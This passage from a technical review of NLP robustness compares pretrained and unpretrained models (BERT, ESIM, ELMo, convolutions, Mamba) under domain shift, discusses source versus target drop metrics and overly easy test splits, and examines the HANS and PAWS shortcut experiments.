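| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |

Without pretraining, BERT is ten points less accurate than ESIM on MultiNLI, and both are at chance on HANS. Self-attention and joint encoding evidently help little by themselves. The randomly initialised BERT is only one point more accurate than the BiLSTM that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, which encoded the two sentences separately.

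The HANS scores don't show which of the two unpretrained models is more robust. The transformer's score falls less than ESIM's (18.0 points compared with 29.0) only because the transformer started closer to 50%. The PAWS scores don't show this either, because the 1.7-point gap between the two models is smaller than the transformer's standard deviation over five training runs, and even the pretrained model scores below 50%.

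*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) reports a second control, a transformer with BERT's architecture but no pretraining. It reached 66.3% on MultiNLI, close to Tu and colleagues' result, but only 14.9 F1 on SQuAD after 500,000 training steps, compared with 86.5 F1 for the pretrained version. BiDAF, an LSTM reader without a pretrained network, reaches 77.2 on SQuAD's test set, so the transformer needed pretraining far more than the LSTM did.

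These controls may underestimate what an unpretrained transformer can do. Tu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all their models, which is normal for fine-tuning but very low for training from random weights. ESIM also usually starts from GloVe vectors, while the randomly initialised BERT has to learn its word vectors from the labelled pairs. A smaller transformer with GloVe vectors and its own training settings would make for a fairer comparison with an LSTM.

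The two controls show that self-attention alone is not enough for BERT's high scores, but neither measures accuracy on ordinary text from a new source. A transformer that has barely learned SQuAD cannot show whether self-attention reduces the drop in accuracy on such text. The controls also leave open whether transformers benefit more from pretraining than other networks do.

### A pretrained LSTM

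ELMo, the pretrained LSTM, makes it possible to test this. Its pretraining task was to predict the next word in each reading direction. Yogatama and colleagues built a reader from ELMo, which has almost 100 million parameters, and compared it with BERT Base, which has 110 million. They trained both on SQuAD and tested them without further training on four other sources of questions:

- TriviaQA has questions by trivia enthusiasts, paired with web pages and Wikipedia articles.
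- QuAC has dialogues in which a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article.
- QA-SRL asks about the participants in an event that a sentence describes.
- QA-ZRE turns the relations in a database of facts into questions.

The next table gives the F1 scores. Its last column shows what BERT would have scored if it had dropped by as much as the ELMo reader did on the probit scale.

| Test set | ELMo reader | BERT Base | BERT with ELMo's probit drop |
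|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training source) | 81.8 | 86.5 | – |
| TriviaQA | 32.9 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| QuAC | 45.0 | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| QA-SRL | 68.7 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| QA-ZRE | 60.2 | 55.3 | 67.5 |

BERT and the pretrained LSTM both lose about 30 points on average. BERT leads by 4.7 points on SQuAD and by an average of 4.5 on the other sets, so its advantage carries over but doesn't grow. It does better than its SQuAD score would suggest on QuAC and QA-SRL and worse on TriviaQA and QA-ZRE. The TriviaQA scores are the least certain because they come from only 300 questions. On QA-ZRE, the pretrained LSTM scores higher than BERT. The similar average drops agree with the SQuAD leaderboard, where an ensemble with ELMo features lay near the same trend as BERT.

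However, BERT did much better than ELMo in the opposite direction. Yogatama and colleagues also trained both models on TriviaQA, QuAC, QA-SRL, QA-ZRE and inference data, then tested them on SQuAD before any SQuAD training. BERT scored 62.9 F1 and ELMo 43.3. Without matching scores on the training sources, BERT's 20-point lead could reflect either better transfer or better learning of the original tasks.

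The comparison between BERT and the ELMo reader also does not isolate the effect of architecture. The ELMo reader uses BiDAF's attention layer to relate the question to the passage, so the comparison is between an LSTM with some attention and a network built from self-attention. The two models were also pretrained on different text and different tasks, so even if BERT had shown a smaller drop, its architecture would have been only one of several possible reasons.

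Sentiment analysis gives a similar result. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, accuracy fell from IMDb to Yelp, Amazon and Twitter by a mean of 14.0 points for the BiLSTM, 5.5 for the LSTM with ELMo and 8.7 for BERT. On the probit scale, the mean drops are 0.42, 0.19 and 0.39. Adding ELMo, a pretrained LSTM, cut the drop by more than half. Replacing it with BERT, a pretrained transformer, raised accuracy on all three sources but did not improve robustness by this measure. The BiLSTM had no pretrained word vectors, so GloVe might also have provided some of ELMo's benefit.

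Some evidence even favours LSTMs. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed particular grammatical constructions from the training text of LSTM and transformer language models and tested whether the models could still judge those constructions correctly. It concludes that transformers are better at memorising the structure of their training data but less able than LSTMs to form robust linguistic generalisations. A sentence can have an unfamiliar construction without coming from a new domain, so this result may not carry over to reviews or news. But it weakens the assumption that self-attention naturally leads to more general rules.

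### Pretrained convolutions

*Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-matched comparison of architectures. The researchers started from T5, a transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and replaced its self-attention with convolutions. All models had about 230 million parameters, and pretraining used the same web text, number of steps and task, which was to restore missing spans of text. They also trained every model without pretraining, so each architecture can be compared with and without it.

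They tried three kinds of convolution. The lightweight version shares its filter weights across many parts of the word vectors, the dynamic version computes a new filter at each position, and the dilated version uses wider filters in the later layers, up to 31 positions. The accuracies below are percentages measured on text from the training source.

| Model | IMDb, no pretraining | IMDb, pretrained | SST-2, no pretraining | SST-2, pretrained |
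|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.81 | 94.16 | 78.44 | 92.09 |
| Lightweight convolution | 85.88 | 93.60 | 81.65 | 92.20 |
| Dilated convolution | 85.84 | 93.92 | 79.01 | 92.09 |
| Dynamic convolution | 85.69 | 93.35 | 82.80 | 91.59 |

Pretraining adds 7 to 14 points to every model, and the four pretrained models are within one point of each other. The transformer gains the most on both datasets, mainly because it starts lowest. So on sentiment, most of a pretrained transformer's advantage over an unpretrained network comes from pretraining, at least for ID accuracy.

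Tay and colleagues did not test domain shift. They fine-tuned models separately on IMDb and SST-2, the pair on which BERT's advantage over older models is hardest to explain, but reported each model's accuracy only on the dataset it was fine-tuned on. Their one test outside the training distribution was COGS, in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas and the test sentences combine familiar words in new ways. Transformers and convolutions both scored 95% on familiar combinations, but 77.5% and 76.9% respectively on new ones. COGS tests compositional generalisation, which is a different problem from handling text by new writers on new subjects.

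Sentence pairs were again the exception. The pretrained convolutions scored about 75% on MultiNLI, compared with about 84% for transformers, and about 70 F1 on SQuAD, compared with about 90. Tay and colleagues attribute these gaps to the fact that the convolutions don't compare the two texts. Adding one layer of attention across the texts to the encoder raised MultiNLI accuracy to about 83%, so nearly all of the transformer's advantage on that task came from a component that other architectures can also use.

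That component works very well with pretraining but fails without it. The randomly initialised BERT has attention across both sentences in all 12 layers and still scores 67.9%. For inference, the architecture seems to matter mainly because it lets a pretrained network use what it has learned about words to compare two sentences. These experiments do not test whether this also reduces the drop on new text.

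### Differences among transformers

Awadalla and colleagues compared three transformer designs in their study of question answering. In encoder-only models such as BERT, each word can attend to words on both sides. In decoder-only models such as GPT-2, each word can attend only to earlier words. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART use a two-sided encoder to read the input and a one-sided decoder to produce the output. The researchers gave all the models the same type of output layer, which marks the start and end of the answer, and fine-tuned them on SQuAD. Models with the same SQuAD score did about equally well on the other datasets, regardless of design.

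Bidirectional attention thus gave no visible robustness beyond its effect on ID accuracy. However, the models were pretrained on different corpora, so more varied pretraining text could have offset a less robust design in the decoder-only models. All the models also use self-attention, so comparing them does not test whether self-attention itself affects robustness.

### State-space models

Newer recurrent designs make a fairer rival to the transformer than ELMo, since researchers have pretrained them at similar sizes on hundreds of billions of tokens. One is Mamba, a state-space model. Like an LSTM, it reads a text in order and compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size. For an input xₜ at position t, the basic update is:

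hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

yₜ = C·hₜ

Here h is the state, y is the output, and A, B and C are matrices. In earlier state-space models these matrices are the same at every position. Mamba makes the update depend on the current input, so it can keep more of an important word and less of an unimportant one.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers*, compared Mamba with transformers as search rerankers, which sort a list of passages by relevance to a query. They fine-tuned all the models on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, and tested them on 13 other datasets, including medical, financial and scientific text. Their measure, NDCG@10, gives more credit for relevant passages ranked higher in the top ten.

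A recurrent network can evidently match a transformer on new text when both are pretrained. The recurrent network Mamba-2 averaged 53.6 on the new datasets, while the transformers OPT and Llama 3.2 averaged 52.7 and 50.1, all with about 1.3 billion parameters. OPT beat Mamba-2 on seven of the 13 datasets, lost on five and tied on one. Mamba-2 had the higher average mostly because it led by more on a few datasets, such as 39.2 to 32.8 on medical questions.

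The size of the drop is harder to establish. The published MS MARCO scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 are identical to those for the 370-million-parameter version on all three test sets, which looks like a copying error. Llama 3.2 has the best scores of the three on MS MARCO and the worst average elsewhere, even though it was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Mamba-2. Yan and colleagues point out that the models were pretrained on different corpora with different amounts of compute, so the comparison does not isolate architecture.

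Evidence on pretrained recurrent networks is still thin, and the reranking results may not carry over to classification. The theoretical analysis in *START* (2024) suggests that Mamba's input-dependent matrices can accumulate features specific to the training domain as it processes its input, which would make it generalise worse. *START* studies images, however, and the reranking results show no such weakness relative to transformers. A sentiment or inference test with matched pretraining text would be more informative.

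## How the choice of measure and test split changes the answer

Accuracy, pretraining and architecture are all proposed explanations for a smaller source drop. But the source drop reflects both the harm from training on the wrong domain and any difference in difficulty between the old and new test sets. If the new text is harder even for a model trained on it, a large source drop does not mean that the model transferred badly. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the target drop as well. Using the target drop changes the result of several comparisons between transformers and older models.

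### Four kinds of shift

Let SS be a model's ID score, ST its OOD score, and TT the score it would reach on the new domain if trained there. The source drop is SS − ST and the target drop is TT − ST, so:

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term in brackets is the in-domain difference. It is positive when the target domain is harder for the model, and it does not depend on how well the model transfers.

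Calderon and colleagues distinguish four scenarios by whether each of the two drops is positive or negative. They illustrate the scenarios with a hypothetical model that scores 90 on domain A, 80 on domain B and 70 on domain C when it is trained and tested on the same domain.

| Scenario | Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
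| Observed | A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge | C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The classic and observed scenarios both have a source drop of 15 points, but training on the target domain would raise the score by 5 points in the classic scenario and lower it by 5 in the observed one. In the unobserved scenario, the score rises by 15 points after the shift, so it is easy to miss that training on the target domain would have added another 5.

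The target drop can be negative, meaning that a model trained on another domain does better on the target domain than a model trained on the target domain itself. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary maths problems and tested on graduate ones. It can solve the few warm-up problems in the graduate set, while a model trained only on graduate problems may never learn the basics. Noise can also make a small target drop negative.

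### A benchmark for measuring both drops

Computing a target drop requires labelled training data from the new domain, and many benchmarks have only test data for it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark in which every domain can serve as source or target. It covers sentiment, inference, question answering, sentiment towards particular aspects of a product or service, and question, summary and title generation. The sentiment domains are five kinds of Amazon product and airline reviews, with 10,000 training reviews each. For question answering, annotators sorted the Wikipedia articles in SQuAD into six topics, such as history and technology.

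The domains within a task have the same amount of labelled data and the same mix of labels. In question answering, for example, 20% of the questions in each domain have no answer. When this share varied between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa Large's average drop hardly changed, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. A change in the mix of labels can therefore cause large drops on individual shifts without much effect on the average.

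If every domain serves equally often as source and target, SS and TT have the same average, so the average source drop equals the average target drop. The choice of measure then matters only for individual shifts, or for a selection of shifts that favours harder or easier targets. It also affects how much the drops vary from shift to shift:

Var(source drop) = Var(SS) + Var(ST) − 2·Cov(SS, ST)

Var(target drop) = Var(TT) + Var(ST) − 2·Cov(TT, ST)

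SS and TT also have the same variance, so the difference between the two lines is 2·[Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]. The source drop therefore varies more when the OOD score depends more on the difficulty of the target domain than on the model's score in its own domain. Calderon and colleagues found this in all seven tasks. For fine-tuned inference models, the rank correlation of the OOD score was 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. ID scores predicted OOD scores well on the SQuAD leaderboard, which is consistent with these correlations because the leaderboard trend compares many models on one shift, while the correlations compare many shifts for one model.

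A large source drop often reflects a harder target domain. In fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference accounts for 83% of the variance in source drops for inference, 75% for question answering and 95% for summarisation, but only 34% for sentiment and 27% for aspect-based sentiment. Part of this relationship is built in, because the source drop is the sum of the in-domain difference and the target drop. A high percentage means that the in-domain difference varies much more than the target drop, which can still be large. In aspect-based sentiment, RoBERTa Large falls from an average F1 score of 73.3 within domains to 49.4 across them. Harder and easier targets cancel out in this average, so target difficulty does not explain the fall.

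A better argument for the target drop is that, in sentiment analysis, it correlates more strongly than the source drop with the distance between domains. Calderon and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the domains' word frequencies. For fine-tuned sentiment models, its rank correlation was 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. In natural language inference and question answering, neither correlation reached 0.2.

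GPT-4 shows how far the two measures can differ. Its only exposure to the source domain was four solved examples in the prompt. Its worst source drop in sentiment was 11.0 points, but its worst target drop was 2.0, so at least nine of the 11 points must come from a harder target domain.

The benchmark includes no LSTM or bag-of-words model, so it cannot compare these older models with pretrained transformers. But Hendrycks and colleagues tested most of their shifts in both directions and published enough scores to calculate target drops for both groups.

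### Reading comprehension and sentence similarity

The source drops below are from Hendrycks and colleagues. I calculated the target drops from their rounded scores. All values are in points of exact match on ReCoRD.

| Model | CNN to Daily Mail, source drop | CNN to Daily Mail, target drop | Daily Mail to CNN, source drop | Daily Mail to CNN, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 9.3 | 1.1 | −6.2 | 2.1 |
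| DistilBERT | 10.2 | 1.9 | −7.2 | 1.1 |
| BERT Base | 6.6 | 1.5 | −3.6 | 1.4 |
| BERT Large | 7.4 | 1.4 | −4.3 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

DocQA scores 29.7% on the Daily Mail after training on CNN and 30.8% after training on the Daily Mail itself, a target drop of 1.1 points. RoBERTa's target drop is 0.8 points, so its ten-point advantage over DocQA in source drop shrinks to 0.3 points in target drop. Averaged over both directions, DocQA, DistilBERT and the two BERT models each lose about 1.5 points, and RoBERTa gains about 0.4. These differences are too small to rank the models. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, the lowest OOD score fluctuated substantially from one pass through the training data to the next.

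RoBERTa still stands out. When the models are trained and tested on the same outlet, it scores no lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, while the other four score five to eight points lower. The in-domain difference therefore depends on the model as well as the text, which makes the target drop a weaker correction for difficulty. If pretraining on news made Daily Mail articles easier for RoBERTa, it raised both ST and TT, and the target drop does not reflect this gain, even though a user with only CNN training data would benefit from it.

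For sentence similarity, the pretrained transformers keep their advantage. The next table gives the source drop and then the target drop for each shift, in correlation points. As before, the author calculated the target drops.

| Shift | Bag of words | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to video captions | 35.4 / 56.3 | 37.4 / 47.6 | 2.3 / 2.9 | −0.1 / 0.6 |
| Video to image captions | 41.4 / 20.4 | 40.2 / 30.1 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 3.8 |
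| Headlines to MSRpar news | 16.7 / 36.9 | 68.1 / 48.6 | 17.1 / 8.9 | 15.8 / 11.3 |
| MSRpar news to headlines | 56.7 / 36.5 | 36.5 / 55.9 | 5.8 / 14.0 | 2.9 / 7.4 |

In the shift from image to video captions, the target drop is 47.6 points for the LSTM and 0.6 for RoBERTa. The source drop understates the LSTM's loss here because video captions are about ten points easier for it. Across all four shifts, the target drop is at least 30 points for the LSTM and at most 14 for either transformer. Some of this gap may come from encoding the two sentences separately, which neither measure corrects for.

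Source drop is also misleading for the shift from headlines to MSRpar, where it is slightly smaller for the bag-of-words model than for BERT Base. The bag-of-words model's target drop is 36.9 points, about four times BERT Base's 8.9.

The transformers' own losses also depend on the measure. RoBERTa's source drop is 15.8 points from headlines to MSRpar and 2.9 in reverse, while its target drops are 11.3 and 7.4. Much of the gap between the two source drops comes from MSRpar being harder. BERT Base loses more from headlines to MSRpar when measured by source drop, but more from MSRpar to headlines when measured by target drop.

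### Film reviews on two scales

The scale can matter as much as the reference score. From SST-2 to IMDb, the raw source drops of the ConvNet with GloVe vectors and BERT Base are similar, at 3.8 and 4.4 points. The author's arithmetic on the probit scale gives:

- ConvNet: Φ⁻¹(0.848) − Φ⁻¹(0.810) = 1.028 − 0.878 = 0.15
- BERT Base: Φ⁻¹(0.919) − Φ⁻¹(0.875) = 1.398 − 1.150 = 0.25

By this measure, BERT is less robust than the ConvNet on this shift. Its error rate rises by more than half, from 8.1% to 12.5%, while the ConvNet's rises by a quarter, from 15.2% to 19.0%.

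The target drop favours BERT instead. On IMDb, a ConvNet scores 91.0% when trained on IMDb and 10.0 points less when trained on SST-2. BERT Base scores 91.8% when trained on IMDb and only 4.3 points less when trained on SST-2. Full-length reviews are much easier for the ConvNet than short ones, which hides most of the harm from training on the wrong domain. The two kinds of review are about equally difficult for BERT.

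The next table extends the comparison to other models and the opposite direction. The author calculated its target drops and averages. The last two columns show drops averaged over both directions, so their values are the same for source and target drops.

| Model | SST-2 to IMDb, source drop | SST-2 to IMDb, target drop | IMDb to SST-2, source drop | IMDb to SST-2, target drop | Average drop, points | Average drop, probit |
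|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.8 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 0.26 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 5.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 4.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 0.28 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 3.8 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 0.32 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 9.5 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 17.9 | 0.65 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 5.3 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 0.37 |
| BERT Base | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.24 |
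| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.24 |

BERT's advantage over several older models in the shift from IMDb to SST-2 disappears when each model is compared with the same model trained on SST-2. This shift had provided the main objection to explaining BERT's smaller drops by its higher accuracy. When both are trained on IMDb, BERT and the GloVe ConvNet score nearly the same on IMDb, but BERT leads by 7.6 points on SST-2. BERT also leads by 7.1 points on SST-2 when both are trained there, so it is better at short reviews whichever dataset it was trained on, a difference the IMDb scores did not show. The GloVe LSTM supports the objection better, because BERT's lead over it on SST-2 is 7.7 points when both are trained on IMDb and 4.5 when both are trained on SST-2.

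The averages give a fairer comparison because they do not depend on which domain is harder. In raw points, the transformers lose less than every older model in the table. On the probit scale, they still lose less than the ConvNets and LSTMs, but the bag of words loses about as much as they do, and the average of GloVe vectors loses slightly less. Raw points are the natural choice for estimating how many more reviews a system will get wrong. The probit scale suits comparisons between models that start from very different scores, although there is no fitted baseline for these two shifts to confirm that one should expect equal probit drops.

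Like the source drop, the target drop can be small because a model is weak. The bag of words loses only 2.3 points from IMDb to SST-2 because it reaches only 80.6% on SST-2 even when trained on that dataset. The target drop is also an unfair comparison when one training set is larger or cleaner than the other. Calderon and colleagues could control for these differences, but the pairing of SST-2 with IMDb does not.

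The target drop also doesn't separate a change in the text from a change in the task. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. Moving from SNLI to SICK involves both. A model trained on SICK would learn SICK's narrower notion of contradiction, so the difference in labelling would add to the target drop and be mistaken for poor transfer. Calderon and colleagues avoid most of this problem by leaving out shifts between datasets with different annotation guidelines.

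### Test splits that have become too easy

A better measure does not help if the test has become too easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined which commonly used test splits could still expose a lack of robustness. They collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept the 101 pairs based on 13 widely used training sets. They fine-tuned 19 transformers from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, averaging three runs for all but the largest models.

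Gupta and colleagues considered an OOD split uninformative if at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than three points on the new text. Fourteen splits met this criterion. They also report that models trained on MultiNLI now generalise well to its mismatched genres and to SNLI, but still generalise poorly to DNLI, an inference dataset built from dialogue. In sentiment, the largest T5 model scored 96.0% on SST-2, 97.5% on Yelp and 95.7% on Amazon reviews, so there was almost no drop.

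Because the criterion uses the source drop, it could miss poor transfer when the target is easier than the source. This may have happened with T5, which scores higher on Yelp than on SST-2. However, T5 already scores 97.5% on Yelp, so training on Yelp could add at most 2.5 points, and its target drop must also be small. A model at the criterion's minimum scores, just over 90% in-distribution and 87% on the new text, could in principle have a target drop as high as 13 points.

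Gupta and colleagues' list includes both directions between SST-2 and IMDb, but not ReCoRD or STS-B. The same thresholds can be applied to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020, as the author has done here:

- From SST-2 to IMDb, RoBERTa meets the criterion, with 95.6% in-distribution and a loss of 2.8 points. In the opposite direction it narrowly misses, with a loss of 3.4.
- RoBERTa and BERT Base both meet it on all twelve transfers between restaurant cuisines. At least one of the ConvNets also meets it on nine of them.
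- On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's scores barely change between genres, but its 89.6% on telephone conversations is just below the accuracy threshold.
- On ReCoRD, RoBERTa's accuracy of 71.5% to 73.0% is far too low. The similarity scores are correlations, so an accuracy threshold does not apply to them.

The cuisine splits were therefore already too easy in 2020 to show much about the difference between transformers and ConvNets. RoBERTa's score does not drop in the shift from image to video captions, so that shift is of little use for finding RoBERTa's weaknesses. It is still very useful for comparing RoBERTa with an LSTM whose score falls by half. A split stops being useful for comparing transformers with older models only when the older models also do well on it.

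Whether reading comprehension is robust to domain shift depends largely on whether the topic or the whole dataset changes. None of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested had an F1 score above 90 and a similar score on new text. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the best score was 66.6, 24.9 points below the same model's in-distribution score. By contrast, RoBERTa Large lost an average of 0.3 points when Calderon and colleagues changed only the topic of the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD. Moving to NewsQA changes the writing, the questions and the way they were collected, and NewsQA may be harder even for models trained on it.

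Yuan and colleagues (2023) responded to easy splits by proposing a new benchmark, BOSS, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, while Gupta and colleagues sorted existing splits into those that are still useful and those that are no longer useful. A new benchmark is not necessarily harder. Gupta and colleagues point out that another one, GLUE-X, includes the mismatched MultiNLI genres and SNLI but leaves out DNLI. In 2025, Kumar and Mishra still found "no unified metrics or benchmarks" for robustness.

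Calderon and colleagues cite BOSS among benchmarks that select particularly hard examples. Strong models can still fail on such examples, whereas they now make few errors on the cuisine splits. But hard examples also tend to make the target domain harder than the source, which inflates the source drop even for a model that transfers well. To tell difficulty from poor transfer, researchers would also need labelled training data for the hard targets, so that they could measure how well a model does when trained on that data.

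## Whether pretrained models avoid shortcuts in natural language inference

Pretrained models do better than older ones on some of the challenge sets that researchers write to make a shortcut fail. Pretraining may let a model handle sentence patterns that are absent from its labelled data, or it may only help the model learn from patterns that occur there a few times. Tu and colleagues argue for the second explanation, against what they call a common impression that diverse pretraining text is enough.

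### The word-overlap shortcut and HANS

In an inference pair, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge":

- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails it.
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the first pair right and the second wrong. To get both right, it has to work out who paid whom. The MultiNLI (MNLI) training data rarely require this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care",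 and a model can handle those with a second shortcut.

HANS tests three versions of the rule. In the lexical overlap version, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In the subsequence version, it repeats consecutive words from the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the constituent version, those words also form a complete grammatical unit, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". Each version has five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed pairs, with 1,000 pairs per template. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one non-entailment label. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and only the non-entailed pairs can show whether a model uses the shortcut.

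McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA aligns the words of the two sentences but ignores word order, so it counts as a bag-of-words model. ESIM is the LSTM network from the earlier comparisons, and SPINN combines words into phrases using a parse tree. Scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed (average) | Not entailed, lexical overlap | Not entailed, subsequence | Not entailed, constituent |
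|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT Base | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT does best on two of the three non-entailed groups but scores far below 50% on all three. SPINN does slightly better than BERT on subsequences, probably because the repeated words do not form a unit in its parse tree. BERT correctly labels 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object. Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, but the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not following the overlap rule.

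### Training on some constructions and testing on others

The older models fail on HANS largely because of their training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs generated from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99% on every part. DA scored only 26% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs because it does not represent word order, which determines the correct label for those pairs.

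A model could reach 100% by memorising the templates, so the experimenters also withheld six templates at a time from the added data and tested on those six. Averaging the published scores over the 15 non-entailed templates gives 56% for BERT and 35% for ESIM. On the 15 entailed templates the averages are 73% and 71%, so BERT's lead does not come from answering "non-entailment" more often. BERT scored higher on ten of the non-entailed templates, ESIM scored higher on three, and they tied on two. BERT scored 98% and ESIM 0% on pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", while both scored 0% on passives.

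This is some evidence that BERT can handle constructions missing from its labelled data if other constructions in that data contradict the shortcut. The added HANS pairs also helped BERT on comparative sentences from another source ("more nasty than"). Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs among these rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Each score appears to come from a single training run, and BERT and ESIM differ in architecture as well as pretraining.

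### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed counterexamples. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, about 0.2% of the 393,000 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, so the two counts evidently use different criteria. ESIM and the BERT without pretraining were trained on the same pairs but stayed at chance on HANS, unlike the pretrained BERT Base.

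To test whether the rare pairs were responsible, the experimenters proceeded in four steps:

1. For every neutral or contradictory pair in MNLI, they computed the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.
2. They sorted these pairs by overlap and removed growing numbers of them, starting with the highest.
3. As a control, they removed equal numbers of training pairs at random.
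4. They fine-tuned the models on each reduced dataset and tested them on HANS.

Removing training examples at random did not change HANS accuracy. Removing high-overlap pairs lowered it steadily, and once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to unseen patterns.

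The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It removes 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs. That is far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models must also have been learning from pairs with partial overlap. The removal also makes overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data. A model trained on that data may use the shortcut because nothing in the data contradicts it, even if the model could represent the grammar. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects. In the artificial tasks of *Learning Which Features Matter*, the public RoBERTa Base tended to follow a grammatical rule over a surface rule, even when no training example contradicted the surface rule.

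Removing fewer counterexamples gives cleaner evidence that these rare pairs matter, because such a small change could hardly have affected the overall strength of the shortcut. Tu and colleagues trained BERT Base on Quora question pairs together with three inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI and HANS), which raised its accuracy on the PAWS paraphrase set from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs.

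Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT Base's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. With up to 20 passes, Tu and colleagues obtained 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, while MNLI accuracy was nearly the same (84.5% and 84.0%). Stopping training when in-distribution accuracy levels off will therefore miss much of this gain.

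### Why PAWS is harder

The gains on HANS did not carry over to PAWS. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS from pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They used a language model to swap words within real sentences, then had people correct the results and judge whether the two versions were paraphrases. For sentences from Wikipedia, they also produced reworded versions by translating them into German and back.

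Models trained only on Quora pairs scored between 29% and 39% on the Quora part of PAWS, and BERT scored 33.5%. About 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about the same. Longer fine-tuning raised BERT Base's score only to 36.1%.

Tu and colleagues found 247 counterexamples of this kind in the Quora data, and they argue that PAWS patterns take more examples to learn than HANS patterns. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. Accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences grew longer.

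With enough counterexamples in the training data, a model could do nearly as well as BERT without its pretraining. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, which raised BERT's accuracy to 85.0% and that of DIIN, a convolutional network with GloVe vectors, to 83.8%. DIIN has only 590,000 parameters, compared with over 100 million for BERT. The bag-of-words model stayed at 30.0%, and a BiLSTM (57.6%) and ESIM (66.5%) also scored below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

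DIIN's results also complicate the claim that pretrained models learn better from few examples. After training on 6,000 PAWS pairs, DIIN and BERT had both risen from about 30% to 74% on a measure that combines precision and recall over all decision thresholds. Pretraining evidently helped BERT much more with the rare counterexamples to the HANS shortcut than with the PAWS pairs.

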